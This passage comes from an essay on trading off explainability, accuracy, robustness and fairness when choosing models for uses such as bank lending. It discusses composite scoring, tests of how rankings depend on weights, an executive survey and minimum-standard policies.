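- Drift is how well the ranking of important features holds up on later data.
- Fairness is how rarely the outcome changes when the program compares people with similar people from another group, such as the other sex.

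De and colleagues weighted every aspect equally in their experiments, but readers can test other weights using the published ratings. One task was lead scoring, which means predicting which potential customers will buy. The last two columns below give half the weight to one aspect and divide the rest equally among the others.

| Model | Explainability | Robustness | Performance | Drift | Equal weights | Half on explainability | Half on performance |
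|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 44.2 | 91.2 | 100 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| XGBoost | 95.1 | 30.2 | 91.8 | 99 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| Support vector machine | 89.3 | 47.0 | 90.2 | 99 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Neural network | 88.1 | 42.3 | 88.2 | 100 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

A different model wins under each set of weights, and XGBoost moves from last place to first. Only the neural network could never win, because logistic regression is at least as good on every aspect. XGBoost has the best performance rating but does not win even when performance counts for half. Robustness has more influence than its weight suggests, because the robustness ratings differ by almost 17 points and the performance ratings by less than 4.

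Changing the weights does not always change the winner. In predicting vehicle prices, linear regression led by almost 9 points at equal weights and stayed ahead under the other two sets of weights.

The vehicle task also shows how narrow the explainability rating is. XGBoost scored 99.4 and linear regression 93.4, although most people would find the linear model much easier to follow. The rating depends on how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, not on whether anyone can read the model. The bank's loan formula would score well because seven of its eight kinds of applicant are one change away from the opposite decision, and a secret neural network that made the same decisions would score equally well.

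In a separate study of loan approvals, De and colleagues rejected a model despite its high average score. It scored 88.5% for precision, 92.9 for explainability and 98.4 for average robustness, but only 49.8 for fairness across combinations of gender and marital status, giving an average of 82.4. They decided that the model could not be deployed, mainly because of its bias against women, especially unmarried women. In effect, they required a minimum level of fairness.

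### Newer composite scores

Giving every measure equal weight can still favour one quality over another, because a quality's total weight depends on how many measures represent it. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) averages eight measures equally to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability. Three measure classification and five measure reliability or error in the predicted probabilities, so the second group gets 62.5% of the weight.

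Double counting can also happen within a single criterion. In the master's thesis *VERIFAI*, Göllner (2023) calculates fairness as the share of fairness measures that show no bias. These measures include balanced accuracy both as a difference between groups and as a ratio, so one disparity can count twice.

A composite score can also leave out an essential criterion. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) calculates a "trust score" by averaging the stability and faithfulness of a model's explanations, weighted equally by default. The score does not include predictive performance, so a model whose predictions are usually wrong could still receive the maximum score.

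Some developers test how much their rankings depend on the weights they chose. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run a shop, gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Raising reliability to 40% at the expense of business results swaps the fifth and sixth of seven agents and changes nothing else in the ranking. This is reassuring, but the criteria hardly conflict at the top of the leaderboard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on business results, and a calculation from the published averages suggests that it also came first on reliability. Changing the weights tests a ranking properly only when different candidates lead on different criteria.

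A ranking of models can also stay the same under new weights but change under a new measure. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes an index of how stable the explanations of a machine-learning model used in business are, giving the most weight to the top-ranked features. The ranking of models was the same under five weighting schemes. But boosted-tree models scored 0.85 to 0.92 on this index and only 0.14 to 0.49 on an older measure based on the worst case across all features. Both results can be correct, since the main reasons in an explanation may stay the same while minor ones vary.

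Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, note that researchers often use measures of responsible AI to track progress but have done less to check whether those measures are reliable. One alternative to combining the measures is to report each one separately. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) shows 45 models as rows of coloured cells, with one cell for each of 25 measures, including several for interpretability and data efficiency. Readers can see where each model is weak, but they still have to choose between the models.

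### Trying many weights at once

Steinle, of the US research organisation MITRE, proposes drawing many sets of weights at random and counting how often each model wins. If the bank drew the weight on accuracy evenly from 0 to 1, A would win 91% of the time, B 6% and C 3%. If it were already sure that the weight should be at least 0.90, the shares would be 9%, 59% and 32%. The method lets the bank express uncertainty about its priorities and shows how often a different weight would change the result, but someone still has to choose the range.

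Steinle tried the method on published trustworthiness scores for language models. GPT-4 came first when robustness had most of the weight, and Llama-2 came first when the weights were equal or when avoiding toxic text had most of the weight. Sampling always produced a single overall winner, whereas keeping only the models on the Pareto frontier never removed more than about half the candidates.

About half of the models on the frontier never won under any of the 100 million sets of weights tried. In the loan example, a model with an accuracy of 0.883 and an explanation score of 0.6 would be on the frontier, since B is less accurate and C is harder to explain. But any weight on accuracy high enough for it to beat B would make C the winner. Steinle concludes that being on the frontier is a poor test of trustworthiness, but this assumes that a weighted sum is the right rule. If the bank required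 an accuracy of at least 0.882 and then took the best-explained model, it would choose the model with 0.883.

### What bank executives say they would choose

*Why AI at Scale Needs Governance at Speed* reports on a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, which FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, conducted in June and July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% would consider less transparent AI for better performance.

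Reports of this finding differ on how willing the executives were to use such a model. EconoTimes writes that they would "consider" one, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) says they would be "willing to use" one, and *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) says they would "choose" one. Gibson also specifies that the black box had to offer better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative. Better returns and liquidity benefit the bank but do not necessarily mean more accurate decisions about applicants.

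The published finding does not specify how much better the model had to be. An executive who would take C for one extra percentage point of accuracy and one who would want ten points could both have agreed. It also does not distinguish between uses such as refusing loans and managing the bank's cash. The finding is therefore good evidence that most of these executives do not put explainability strictly first, but it shows little about how much weight they give it.

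Microsoft and the software company SAS sponsored the survey, and both have a commercial interest in the subject. In October 2026, SAS announced that its AI governance product was available on Microsoft's online marketplace (SAS, 2026).

Other answers suggest that many banks could not enforce a rule for choosing models even if they had one. Only 18% of the executives reported fully operational, embedded governance of AI models, and 92% said at least one model at their bank ran outside formal governance. On average, a fifth of a bank's models ran outside formal governance.

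### A fixed minimum or a decision for each use

The argument for a fixed minimum of explainability in high-stakes uses is that a weighted score lets enough accuracy make up for any loss of explanation. That may be acceptable for finding sales leads, but when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the bank gets much of the benefit of greater accuracy, while refused applicants suffer most from a poor explanation. A minimum stops the bank from trading away their explanation for accuracy. In the EU, refused applicants can have a legal right to an explanation, which the bank is not free to trade away. If Rudin is right that an interpretable model is usually about as accurate, the minimum will usually sacrifice little accuracy.

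Steinle objects that putting interpretability first leaves out other qualities, such as fairness, privacy and security, some of which can get worse as a model becomes easier to interpret. It also gives no clear answer when a black box is much more accurate. Steinle would weigh the criteria according to the setting. Attackers can use explanations to extract private data or copy a model, so a system that is likely to be attacked, such as one that detects fraud, may need to explain less than one that advises doctors. De and colleagues also think the weights should depend on the use, and would ask for more explainability and fairness in a model that predicts disease than in one that predicts which customers will leave.

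High stakes make explanation more important, but they also make errors more serious, so the more explainable model is not always the better choice. If a hospital's minimum standard for explainability forced it to use model A instead of model C, it would make 3,000 more errors per 100,000 patients. The UK citizens' juries preferred accuracy in medicine largely for this reason. Banking supervisors also allow some discretion when a less explainable model performs better.

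When teams decide by context, one that has already built model C can usually find a reason why its case is special. ComplAI's recommended procedure reduces this problem. The person responsible for the product assesses the risks and sets a minimum for each aspect before the data scientists build any models, and the software then blocks models that fall short. The minimums still depend on the context, but nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite model without openly changing the policy.

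The value of a minimum explainability requirement depends on how explainability is measured, and a black box could pass one based on ComplAI's explainability rating. For every refusal, the bank could instead require its staff to name a realistic change that would have secured the loan, and to confirm it by running the model again. A black box might also pass this test, but each refused applicant would at least receive a true and usable answer. A regulator looking for a pattern across all applicants would need a different test, such as whether an independent reviewer could find a fault that the regulator had planted in the model.
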